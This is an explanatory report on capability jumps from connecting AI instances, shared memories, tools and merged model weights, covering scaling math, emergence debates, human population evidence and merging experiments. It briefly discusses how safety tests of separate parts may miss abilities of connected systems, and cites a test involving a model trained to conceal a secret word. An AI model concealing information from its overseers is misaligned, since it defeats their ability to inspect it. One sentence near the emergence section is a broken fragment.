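# Capability jumps from connecting separate AI instances, memories, models and tools

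## What can be connected, and what counts as a jump

AI developers mostly test their models one at a time, but people connect them in use. They merge the weights of two models into one, give several running copies shared notes, let copies message each other, and attach search engines, databases and other software. A capability jump from connection is a sudden gain that comes from connecting the parts, without a new and larger model, and that tests of the separate parts would not have predicted.

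This question matters for safety because tests and safeguards usually apply to the individual parts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that most alignment methods were designed for a single powerful system. It argues that general capability might instead appear first across a network of agents, none of which has it alone. This could happen gradually, or suddenly if, for instance, someone introduces a better program for dividing up the work. The paper offers no experiment to support this argument about the future. Even with single models, developers often cannot foresee how and why new capabilities arise, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

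### Models, instances and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. A company that offers a model to the public runs many copies of it at once. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own task and its own context, which consists of the instructions, conversation and documents that the model takes as input at that moment. Two instances of the same model have identical weights but may have different information in their contexts, because nothing passes from one context to the other unless a channel connects them.

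An instance by itself only produces text. When that text contains a request, such as to search the web or run a program, the software around the instance, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the context. An instance that repeats this loop over many steps to pursue a goal is called an agent.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an agent as a model that does the reasoning, a set of possible tool calls, a memory, and a rule that maps the history so far to the next action. An agent that uses ten tools and reviews its own work still counts as a single-agent system under this definition, because one instance does everything in one loop. A multi-agent system (or agent team) needs at least two such loops.

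### Four kinds of link

Model merging, the deepest kind of connection, combines the weights of separately trained models by arithmetic, with no further training. In the simplest case, each weight in the merged model is the average of the weights in the same position in two original models. The result is one ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than an original model of the same size. The usual comparison is joint training, in which developers train one model on all the tasks together.

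A shared memory store is a record outside the model, such as a folder of notes or a database, that several instances can read and write. It lets one instance use what another worked out last week, without changing the model's weights.

Instances can also exchange messages while they work. Kim and colleagues distinguish several layouts. In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and collects the results. In a decentralised team, the agents message each other directly. A hybrid team does both. Kim and colleagues also study "independent" teams, whose members exchange no messages and whose answers the harness pools at the end. These teams are a useful control for the others. A single agent has its whole history in one context, while a team has to condense that history into short notes, which loses some of it and uses tokens for writing and reading. Coordination overhead is the computation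 and time used for communicating instead of doing the task, plus the errors that communicating introduces.

The last kind of connection is to tools, and it needs only one instance. A model has different abilities with a calculator than without one. Connections between tools matter too. An agent may be able to search for a company's accounts, extract the figures and run a statistical program on them, but it couldn't finish the task with only one of those tools.

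Real systems mix all this freely. A memory store, for example, may reach the agent as one more tool.

Two open standards now handle much of the work of connecting these systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an AI application to outside tools and data. A server lists its tools and describes the input and output of each, and any application that follows the standard can call them. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other, including agents built and run by different companies. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured description of its skills, address and security requirements. Another agent reads the card and sends it a task, which can run for a long time, report progress, and pause for more input.

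Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, illustrate the division of labour between MCP and A2A with a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. The restaurant's agent reads the stock list through MCP. Through A2A, it asks suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times, and a supplier's agent may offer a substitute. The restaurant's agent never sees how the supplier's agent works inside, and does not need to. But this means that whoever tested the restaurant's agent beforehand had no access to the suppliers' agents it would later work with.

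Both standards are widely used. In a July release post, the MCP maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though this overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and its first stable version followed in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back it, and Huawei uses it to link its operating system's built-in assistant with agents inside individual apps. The tools to build large connected systems therefore exist, but this doesn't show whether such systems will do anything surprising.

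### Better, better than the parts, and suddenly better

People who say connected systems are "more than the sum of their parts" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the connected system does better than one of its members. This is frequently true and often uninteresting. Tomašev and colleagues describe a team that writes a financial report: one agent searches for filings, another extracts the numbers, another runs the analysis, and a coordinator assembles the result. The team can do a job that no member can do alone. But each member lacks the others' tools, and one agent with all the tools might have written the same report.

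A *superadditive gain* is a stronger claim, that the connected system achieves more than its parts do separately with the same total resources. Testing this requires a *matched budget*, meaning that the connected system and the single agent get the same total computation and the same tools.

Suppose one agent with a budget of 1 million tokens solves 40% of a set of tasks, and ten connected agents with 1 million tokens each solve 60%. If a single agent with 10 million tokens solves 58%, then 18 of the 20 points gained were available from extra computation alone, and connection accounts for at most two. Those two points could be noise, because with 1,000 tasks in each test, the standard error on the difference between two such scores is about 2.2 points.

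Kim and colleagues complain that earlier comparisons of agent teams let prompts, tools and computation vary all at once, so nobody could tell which had produced the result. They hold all three fixed and vary only how the agents coordinate and which model they run on.

Someone who worries about what an attacker could do with ten agents should still worry about the 60%, whatever its source. A single agent also cannot always make use of 10 million tokens, because its context may fill up or it may keep repeating the same steps. If the single agent given 10 million tokens had stalled at 45%, the team's other 15 points would have been a superadditive gain, and its advantage would have been its ability to turn extra computation into results.

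A *capability jump* is a gain that arrives in one step and lies well above the earlier trend, so identifying one requires an earlier trend measured in the same way. Forecasters sometimes convert the gap into months of ordinary progress. A superadditive gain need not be a jump. The two-point gain in the example would be superadditive if it held up, but it would be too small to notice on a chart. Conversely, a company that suddenly spends ten times as much on each task may produce a jump without any superadditive gain.

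### How a smooth gain can look sudden

Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all go right, and an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It finishes the task with probability $p^{50}$, which is about 0.5% when $p$ is 90% and about 60% when $p$ is 99%.

| Reliability per step | Success on the 50-step task | Longest task with about even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
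| 95% | 7.7% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 36.4% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 693 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), in which the length of task that an agent completes with probability $s$ is $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$. The values in the left-hand column improve steadily and flatten out near the top, but a record of finished tasks alone would show almost no change for a long time and then a jump.

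Connection can change $p$ directly. Suppose a second instance checks each step, fixes nine in ten errors, and never spoils a correct step. Reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, and a task that almost never succeeded now succeeds 60% of the time. Measured in finished tasks, this is a capability jump, and it happens as soon as someone turns on the checker. But a tester who had measured the agent's error rate and the checker's catch rate separately could have calculated the new success rate beforehand. Tests of separate parts would be unsafe to rely on if such jumps were unpredictable, not merely sudden.

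Real agents don't follow $p^{50}$ exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came in. Nearly all the models managed the first step almost perfectly, but within 15 turns even the best performer, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, was getting fewer than half of its runs right. Its reliability did not stay constant, because errors earlier in the context made further errors more likely. Models that reason at length before they answer did not show this effect. Agents can also notice and fix their own mistakes, which raises their reliability. The formula is therefore a guide to the shape of the curve, but a bad way to compute any particular point on it.

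### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have already argued about what counts as a jump in single models as developers made them larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic (adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit ones), OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

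Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came largely from the scoring. Their argument uses the 50-step calculation, with tokens in place of steps. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$ and the answer has $L$ digits, an all-or-nothing score is roughly $p^{L}$, which stays near zero and then climbs steeply as $p$ gradually rises. When they rescored the same GPT-3 outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the curve became smooth. They also ran more test questions and found that the small models scored above chance, but were right too rarely for a small test to detect. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the model ranks the right option first.

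Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this. They warned that exact-match scoring can make small, compounding gains look like emergence. They also checked a smoother measure on six of their tasks and found that it improved while the headline score was still flat, but they could not use it to predict the model size at which the headline score would rise sharply.

the part of the original claim that held up best. A smooth curve that somebody finds afterwards, with a better metric, is no help to a forecaster who needed it beforehand.

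The smooth metric is not always the right one, either. A customer who needs a 50-step job done gets nothing from 45 correct steps. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers who use the same coding agents. One checks the work every few hours and wants higher accuracy per interval, which cannot exceed 100%. The other wants the agent to finish longer tasks within a tolerable error rate, and task length has no ceiling. The same progress therefore levels off on the first engineer's metric but continues on the second's.

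Work since 2025 does not fully support either side. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. Of the other 28, some were noisy, some had no trend, and on some the larger models did worse, so not all of them were jumps.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) seems to offer the best reconciliation. The team trained hundreds of small models, which differed only in their random starting point, on addition problems of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle the longer sums and those that had not. The clusters remained when the team replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.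 Researchers normally train only one model at each size because training is expensive, so each result depends partly on chance and they may see a sudden jump.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed small models through training and found that some skills appeared abruptly, at different moments in different runs, just as the model acquired particular attention patterns (the settings that govern which earlier words feed into a prediction). When they copied those patterns into a version of the model from just before the change, most of the missing performance appeared too. This makes the jumps hard to explain as an artifact of scoring, though the largest model had 410 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to frontier systems. The current position, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues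 (2026) in *Small-Scale Experiments*, is that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a claimed jump survives changes of metric, task subset and prompt, and whether anyone can identify a mechanism. Tests of a team of agents also need a matched budget and repeated runs. Ten agents that share a memory store may succeed on one run because one of them happened to write down the right idea early, then fail on the next because none of them did.

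## Theory: when connection should produce a threshold and when it should not

Six simple mathematical models cover most of the reasons why connected agents might outperform separate ones. In some, the gain rises smoothly and levels off. In others, it rises steeply around one point. One has a true step, with no improvement until the last connection is in place. None describes real agents closely, but they identify what a tester would need to measure before connecting the parts.

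### Repeated attempts and majority votes

The simplest thing to do with many instances is to give them all the same task. If each succeeds with probability $p$, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ instances succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1%, ten instances have a 10% chance of at least one success, a hundred have 63%, and three hundred have 95%. The gain is large but has no threshold, because each extra attempt adds slightly less than the one before. It also doesn't require connecting the instances, since one instance making a hundred fresh attempts has the same 63% chance. Under a matched budget, the superadditive gain is therefore zero.

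The 63% also depends on someone recognising the correct answer among the hundred. Automatic tests can do this for a computer program, but a reader may not be able to tell which of a hundred draft business plans is sound, and picking one at random brings the chance back down to 1%. The 63% depends just as much on failures being independent. If an instance solves 1% of tasks on average because it always solves the same one task in a hundred and never the others, a hundred copies of it will also solve only 1%.

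A group that votes doesn't need to recognise the right answer. If a question has two possible answers and 11 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time, which is worse than a single voter. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, from the eighteenth century.

A majority vote among many voters comes close to having a threshold. With 1,001 independent voters, raising each voter's accuracy from 48% to 52% raises the majority's accuracy from about 10% to about 90%. Anyone who had measured the individual voters could have predicted this jump, provided that the voters were independent.

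Copies of one language model are not. They have the same weights and so make many of the same mistakes. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of voters,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two voters' errors: 0 if they are independent, 1 if they are always right and wrong together. However many voters there are, $N_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, measured $\rho$ for copies of two small Qwen2.5 models. It was 0.58 on arithmetic for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, and between 0.85 and 0.94 on three kinds of task for the one with 3 billion. At 0.58, eleven copies are worth about 1.6 independent voters and a million copies are worth about 1.7. The near-threshold at 50% vanishes.

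This correction is too pessimistic for questions with many possible answers, because the wrong votes are split among several answers while the right votes all go to one. When Ferreira turned up the randomness of the smaller model's output, each copy was right only 47% of the time, yet the most popular answer was right 63% of the time. The extra randomness also made the copies' errors less alike, but it made each copy less accurate, which limits how much randomness a developer can usefully add.

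### Pieces that only work together

A vote combines the copies' answers without sharing the information behind them. But copies that have only the same question in their contexts have little to tell each other. Ferreira tried three ways of letting them communicate (a debate, a shared set of notes, and revising an answer in turn), using the same resources as a vote. All three scored 50%, against 52% for the vote. The test had only 60 arithmetic problems, so it could have missed a difference of several points in either direction, but it showed no sign of a large gain.

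But when the agents know different things, connection alone can produce a true step in capability. Suppose a task needs $k$ facts and each of $k$ agents holds a different one. No agent can do the task alone, and voting doesn't help because every agent fails. The agents still fail when all but one are connected, and succeed once the last one is connected too.

The threshold would be less sharp in many real tasks. If five agents each know one number of a safe's combination, four of them can try every possible value of the missing number, as long as the safe allows enough attempts. An agent might also look up the missing fact elsewhere.

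A more serious objection is that a single agent with all five facts in its context could open the safe too. The step is therefore a superadditive gain only if something prevents this, such as the material being too long for one context or the owners of the facts refusing to release them. A tester with a list of the required facts and who holds each could also predict the step exactly. Nobody has such a list for most tasks, so testing the members of a network can't easily rule out the suggestion by Tomašev and colleagues that general capability could first appear across the network.

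Ferreira built a task of this kind by spreading clues over documents too long for one copy's memory, so a single copy could not solve it. The number of clues a team could combine should then depend on how many facts each copy can pass on correctly. The smaller model passed facts on correctly less than half the time once it had about three to report, while the larger model stayed above half with ten. As expected, teams of the smaller model failed when the task needed more than about three clues. But teams of the larger model didn't solve it reliably either. Wordy messages accumulated over the rounds, and the running answer drifted.

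So the agents need a link that carries the facts intact. If each of five facts independently has a 90% chance of arriving intact, all five do so 59% of the time. Ferreira expects the success rate to rise sharply once the agents can exchange enough text per round, but has not yet shown this.

### Who can reach whom

When links form haphazardly, there is a well-known threshold in how far information can travel. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi worked it out around 1960. Take a very large network and add links between random pairs until each member has $c$ links on average. Let $S$ be the share of members in the largest connected group. A member stays outside that group only if none of its links lead into it, which has probability $e^{-cS}$. Therefore

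$$S = 1-e^{-cS}.$$

When $c$ is at most 1, the only solution is $S=0$, so every cluster holds a negligible share of the members. Above 1, one cluster holds a substantial share, which grows with $c$. A thousand agents with 250 random links between them ($c=0.5$) typically form clusters of no more than a dozen or two. With 1,000 links ($c=2$), about 800 of the agents belong to a single cluster.

| Average links per member | Share of members in the largest group | Chance that five given members all belong to it |
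|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |

This is a threshold in which agents can reach each other, though people sometimes mistake it for a threshold in capability. No agent becomes better at its work when $c$ passes 1. The threshold matters for spreading a software fix or a malicious instruction, because that depends mostly on reach. For a task that needs five particular agents, the relevant column is the last one, which starts to rise noticeably only well after the threshold, and then rises gradually. Each such task becomes possible in one step, but different tasks become possible at different times, so a benchmark of many tasks would show a gradual rise.

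The assumption of random links also fits AI systems poorly, because developers usually connect agents through a hub, such as a coordinator or a shared memory store. A thousand agents around one hub have only about two links each on average, yet all of them can reach one another, compared with 80% in the random network. They become reachable when the developer switches the hub on, without the links having to pass a critical density. Long chains of messages are also unreliable, because errors compound from one agent to the next, as in the 50-step task.

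### New combinations and the work of testing them

When agents can reach more agents, they also have more ideas to combine. Two teams with 100 ideas each can form 4,950 pairs apiece, or 9,900 in all. If they pool their ideas, the total roughly doubles to 19,900, because they can also form 10,000 pairs that take one idea from each team. For combinations of three, pooling roughly quadruples the total, from 323,400 to 1,313,400. In theory, pooling should therefore help more with inventions that have many parts.

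Someone still has to find out which combinations work. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, based a theory of economic growth on recombining old ideas and concluded that growth is ultimately limited more by our capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones than by our capacity to generate them. Suppose the two teams can test 1,000 pairs a year between them. Pooling increases the work ahead of them from ten years to twenty, but they make discoveries at the same rate unless the new pairs are better than the old ones.

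Even if testing took no effort, the gain would not be proportional to the number of pairs. *Recipes and Economic Growth*, by the economist Jones, shows that the best idea found depends on how many ideas have been tried and how rare the very good ones are. Explosive growth in the number of combinations then produces only ordinary exponential growth in the economy. For example, if the value of a pair follows an exponential distribution, the best of 9,900 pairs is worth about 9.8 times the average pair, and the best of 19,900 about 10.5 times. Pooling doubles the number of tries but improves the best result by about 7%.

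Pooling should produce a jump in one situation, when both teams have already tested all their own pairs. They are stuck, and the 10,000 mixed pairs let them make progress again immediately. Quick testing makes this more likely, because teams exhaust their own ideas sooner. Recombination should therefore matter most in areas such as programming and mathematics, where software can check a result, and least where each test takes a month in a laboratory.

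### The cost of coordinating

The last mathematical point is a disadvantage of connecting agents. A team of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ possible channels between pairs, so ten agents have 45 and a hundred have 4,950.

Suppose each agent can process 100,000 tokens per round of work and must read a 1,000-token message from every other agent. In a team of ten, each agent spends 9,000 tokens on reading, which leaves 910,000 for the task across the whole team. A team of 50 has 2.55 million left. A team of 100 has only 100,000 left, because each agent spends 99,000 tokens on reading. A team of two would have almost twice as much. The total left for the task rises smoothly, with no threshold, to a peak at about 50 agents and then falls.

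If a better message format needs only 100 tokens per message, the team of 50 gains less than a factor of two, from 2.55 to 4.76 million. The team of 100 goes from 100,000 to 9 million, a ninetyfold increase on the same budget. A better way of communicating should therefore produce a jump mainly in teams that previously used almost all their tokens on messages and would have looked useless in tests.

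A team of 100 needs only 99 channels if every agent communicates through a coordinator. But in this example the coordinator would use its whole budget on reading, so the developer would have to add a layer of deputies between it and the other agents, and the deputies' summaries would lose some information. The calculation also counts all tokens as equally useful, although the fiftieth agent on a task may have nothing useful to do.

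### Isolated and connected human populations

Human prehistory offers suggestive evidence about what happens when large populations of problem-solvers lose or regain contact, though researchers dispute much of it.

Kremer (1993) assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. More people therefore produce more technology, which supports more people. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another almost completely. Kremer's model implies that the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, but Kremer ranks its technology lower. The last inhabitants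 of Flinders Island died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

If technology had nothing to do with size, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. This evidence is not overwhelming, and the regions also differed in climate, soil and much else. When Kremer fits the equations to the Old World, they predict about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the actual figure. More importantly for jumps, the theory describes continuous acceleration, which Kremer contrasts with theories in which growth suddenly takes off. His theory supports the view that bigger connected populations progress faster over thousands of years, but it gives no reason to expect a jump at the moment of contact.

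*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) does describe a threshold. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while the peoples across the strait in mainland Australia had hundreds more. Some of the difference seems to be because Tasmanians lost tools they once made. At one site, layers from 7,000 years ago contain one bone tool for every three stone tools. Layers from 4,000 years ago contain one for every fifteen, and those from after about 3,500 years ago contain none.

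To explain this, Henrich imagines that everyone in a population of $N$ learners tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount $\alpha$. Results vary, though, with a spread $\beta$, and a lucky few surpass their teacher and become the ones to copy next time. Average skill $\bar z$ then changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577+\ln N).$$

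Skill improves if $N$ exceeds $e^{\alpha/\beta-0.577}$ and decays otherwise. For a hard skill with $\alpha$ eight times $\beta$, the break-even population is about 1,670, so a population of 4,000 improves while one of 1,000 gradually loses the skill. For an easier skill with $\alpha$ five times $\beta$, the break-even population is about 83. In this model, a society can therefore lose its most difficult techniques while it keeps refining its simple ones, as Henrich believes happened in Tasmania.

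By the same equation, two populations of 1,000 that came into regular contact would together pass the break-even point, and a skill that both had been losing would start to improve. Studying either population separately would have given no sign of this. But the level of skill would not jump on contact, because the threshold determines only whether skill rises or falls.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute both the evidence and the equation. They argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easier to make than the baskets and bark canoes Tasmanians went on producing. They also point out that the effect of population depends on people copying the most skilled, and disappears if children learn only from their parents. Of eight studies that compared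 population size with at least one rival explanation, such as environmental risk, six found no link between population and cultural complexity.

The reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, is convincing on the mathematics. As long as people sometimes copy the most skilled, the threshold stays the same and skill only changes more slowly. They also object that the negative studies counted the people in a group, whereas the theory concerns the number who share information, including with neighbouring groups. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test, because prehistoric contact is much harder to measure than population. They left Tasmania, the best-known historical example of the threshold, for a separate paper, and that example remains in doubt.

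*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment that bears more directly on connection. In it, 144 students played a game in which they mixed three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for a virus. Certain mixtures unlocked better ingredients along two separate paths, A and B. After the third discovery on either path, a player could advance only by combining the third ingredient from path A with the third from path B.

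The students played in groups of six for 72 rounds. In half of the 24 groups, all six saw each other's results after every round. The other groups were each split into three pairs, and for the first 36 rounds players saw only their partner's results. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three rounds.

Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found both key ingredients and went on to combine them, while none of the 12 fully connected groups found both. Luck would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 experiments. Fully connected players did better at first, but then they all copied whoever was ahead and ended up on the same path. On average, they reached their best result after just 35 rounds. The isolated pairs made slower progress but often took different paths, so they had something new to share when they came into contact.

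This is the closest thing in the human evidence to a capability jump from connection. Pairs that had stayed on one path could not get past a fixed score, and contact let them exceed it. Russ (2016), summarising the study for Arizona State University, wrote that contact between isolated groups in prehistory may have caused "sudden leaps". But the experimenters built the leap into the game by requiring an ingredient from each path. Mason and Watts found in 2012 that better-connected groups did better at a difficult search problem. Derex and Boyd explain the difference by noting that players in that study could move to any position at any time, so a stuck group could try somewhere else.

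Isolation also has a drawback, because small isolated groups in the real world forget things, whereas players in the remedy game could learn a discovery just by looking at it. The best arrangement is probably partial isolation. In a later model, from *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), intermediate levels of fragmentation produced the most cultural accumulation.

### From people to copies of a language model

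AI instances differ from people in two ways that pull in opposite directions: they can copy information perfectly, and they are much more alike.

In Henrich's equation, a population has to be large because copying loses something each time. Instances can copy a file, a program or a set of weights exactly, so for knowledge in that form $\alpha$ is zero and there is no minimum population. Even two users of a shared memory store can keep a technique reliably. Instances do lose information when they condense what they know into messages, as the drifting answers in Ferreira's clue experiment show.

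Adding more AI instances brings less of most benefits when the instances are similar. Kremer's assumption that twice as many people have twice as many ideas is doubtful for copies that tend to have the same idea. In Henrich's equation, the number of learners matters only through $\beta$, the variation in what they learn from the same lesson. If identical copies all learn the same thing, $\beta$ is close to zero, and adding more of them has almost no effect.

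In three of the 12 partly connected groups in the remedy game, all three pairs took the same path, so they had nothing to combine when they met. That is the share we would expect if each pair had chosen between the two paths at random. Copies of one model may well share a preference. If each pair had a 90% chance of choosing path A, all three would take the same path 73% of the time. Keeping copies apart for a while, which worked well for the students, would then achieve little.

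Copies of a more capable model don't necessarily differ more from one another. In Ferreira's measurements, the larger model was more accurate on arithmetic, but its copies' errors were also more closely correlated (0.92, against 0.58 for the smaller model). This shows that an extra copy of a more accurate model can add less to a group, although two small models from one family cannot establish a trend.

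Copies of one model can still hold different information in their contexts, as a company's instances for legal, financial and engineering work do. The mathematics of complementary pieces applies to them, so connecting them can produce a true step in capability even though their weights are identical.

Time in Henrich's equation is measured in generations, and human populations took centuries to benefit from contact or to suffer from losing it. AI instances can read each other's results within seconds, and a developer can connect thousands of them in an afternoon. A change that would have been gradual in a human population could happen between one test of an AI system and the next.

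The other source of variety is different training. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that mixing different models was the only change they tried that raised debating teams' performance above its ceiling. Models with different training have different knowledge in their weights, so connecting them should offer more than connecting copies, if the link can carry what each knows.

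## Experiments on merging the weights of separate models

The most direct way to combine the knowledge in two models is to merge their weights. Researchers have done this with models of up to 671 billion parameters, and the merged model often outperforms both originals. In the cases researchers have examined closely, the improvement came from combining skills the original models already had. When researchers tested an ability that only joint training had produced, no merged model came close to matching it.

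### How merging works

Most merges start from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training an existing base model further on narrower data, such as mathematics problems, which moves its weights a little. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for the base model's weights and $\theta_k$ for the weights after fine-tuning on task $k$, the task vector is the difference

$$\tau_k=\theta_k-\theta_{\text{base}}.$$

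To merge several fine-tuned models, a developer adds their task vectors back to the base, each multiplied by a chosen mixing weight $\lambda_k$:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_k\lambda_k\tau_k.$$

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.54 in a mathematics model and 0.48 in a Japanese model. The task vectors then have +0.04 and −0.02 in that position. With both mixing weights at one half, the merged model gets 0.51, the average of 0.54 and 0.48. Merging repeats this calculation for every weight in the model.

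Many experiments merge adapters. An adapter is a small set of weight changes that a developer trains while leaving the base model unchanged, so it is already a task vector.

Models nearly always need a common base model to be merged. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) surveys the reasons, one of which is that separately trained networks can order their internal units differently. For example, a network might have two hidden units, the first of which responds to verbs and the second to numbers. Another network, trained from scratch, might have the same two units in the opposite order. The two networks behave identically, but averaging their weights position by position gives two units that each respond weakly to both verbs and numbers. A network with $m$ layers of $n$ units has $(n!)^m$ such equivalent orderings. Models fine-tuned from the same base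 inherit its order, so their units still correspond.

Fine-tuned models also stay close to each other. Under standard smoothness assumptions, the error of an average of two models exceeds their average error by at most an amount proportional to $\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$, the squared distance between their weights. Halving the distance cuts this bound to a quarter.

Two refinements from 2023 and 2024, TIES and DARE, still appear in most comparisons. Both deal with task vectors that interfere with each other, as +0.04 and −0.02 do in the example. TIES keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, works out whether the changes to each weight add up to an increase or a decrease, and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example it would keep +0.04 and drop −0.02. DARE sets a random share $p$ of the changes to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$, so dropping 90%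 of them makes the rest ten times larger.

### Two merges that improved on their parents

*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known success, a model that the Tokyo company Sakana AI built to solve mathematics problems in Japanese. Sakana AI merged one Japanese model with two English-language mathematics models, all descended from the same base with 7 billion parameters. The test had 250 word problems, and an answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The three original models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, and the merged model scored 52.0%.

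An evolutionary algorithm chose the merge settings. It tested settings on 1,069 other problems, kept the best ones, varied them, and repeated this for 1,000 trials. For the version that scored 52.0%, it chose only six numbers, two for each parent. A larger merge, which also ran its computation through extra layers of the Japanese model, scored 55.2%, but a three-point difference on 250 problems is small enough to be due to chance.

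The rise from 30% to 52% came from combining complementary skills, although it looks like a capability jump. The scoring rule required two skills at once, and no parent model was good at both. Someone who had tested the mathematics models in English and the Japanese model on ordinary Japanese text could have expected a large gain from combining them.

The size of the gain would have been much harder to foresee. With settings from a popular guide, merging the same three parents scored 35.2% using DARE and TIES together and 4.4% using TIES alone. A tester who had tried only one standard recipe would have concluded that these models gain little or nothing from merging.

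Akiba and colleagues also fine-tuned each parent on the same 1,069 problems. The best of those six runs reached 43.2%, about two standard errors below the merge. They could not compare the merge with joint training, because the parents' developers had not released their training data. The experiment therefore does not show whether merging can do anything that joint training can't.

The largest merges came a year later, when Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) at the German company TNG Technology Consulting combined two 671-billion-parameter models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in *Assembly of Experts*. R1 reasons at length before it answers, while V3-0324 answers more briefly. Both have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token to only a few of them. The merged model, R1T Chimera, uses the experts from R1 and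 everything else from V3-0324.

Chimera scored about as well as R1 with about 40% fewer output tokens, but it gained no new ability over its stronger parent. On a fixed budget of output tokens, it can answer about 1.7 questions for every one that R1 answers, which benefits anyone paying by the token.

Klagges and colleagues also made a series of merges with increasing shares of R1, all of which worked. The average score on competition mathematics and general conversation rose gradually, but some behavior changed abruptly. R1 writes a marker between its reasoning and its answer. Merges that were less than half R1 generally didn't write this marker, while those that were at least 50.4% R1 usually did. Output length also rose steeply around the halfway point. So a small change in a merge can suddenly change a model's behavior, even when its ability changes smoothly.

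### An ability that merging could not create

A merged model can outperform both of its parent models without gaining a new capability. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested directly whether merging creates new capabilities, using models for which a jointly trained counterpart was available.

The merged models' parents were activation oracles, which are adapters that let a language model read the internal activations of another model, the target (the numbers it computes as it processes text), and answer questions about them. The oracles' developers had trained one parent to classify activations and the other to answer questions about the target's instructions. They had trained a third oracle on both kinds of data together. The test was to name a secret word that a target model had learned to conceal, a task that none of the three oracles had been trained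 to do.

With Qwen3-8B as the base model, neither parent found the word more than 9.5% of the time. The jointly trained oracle found it 23.7% of the time, more than the two parents' scores combined.

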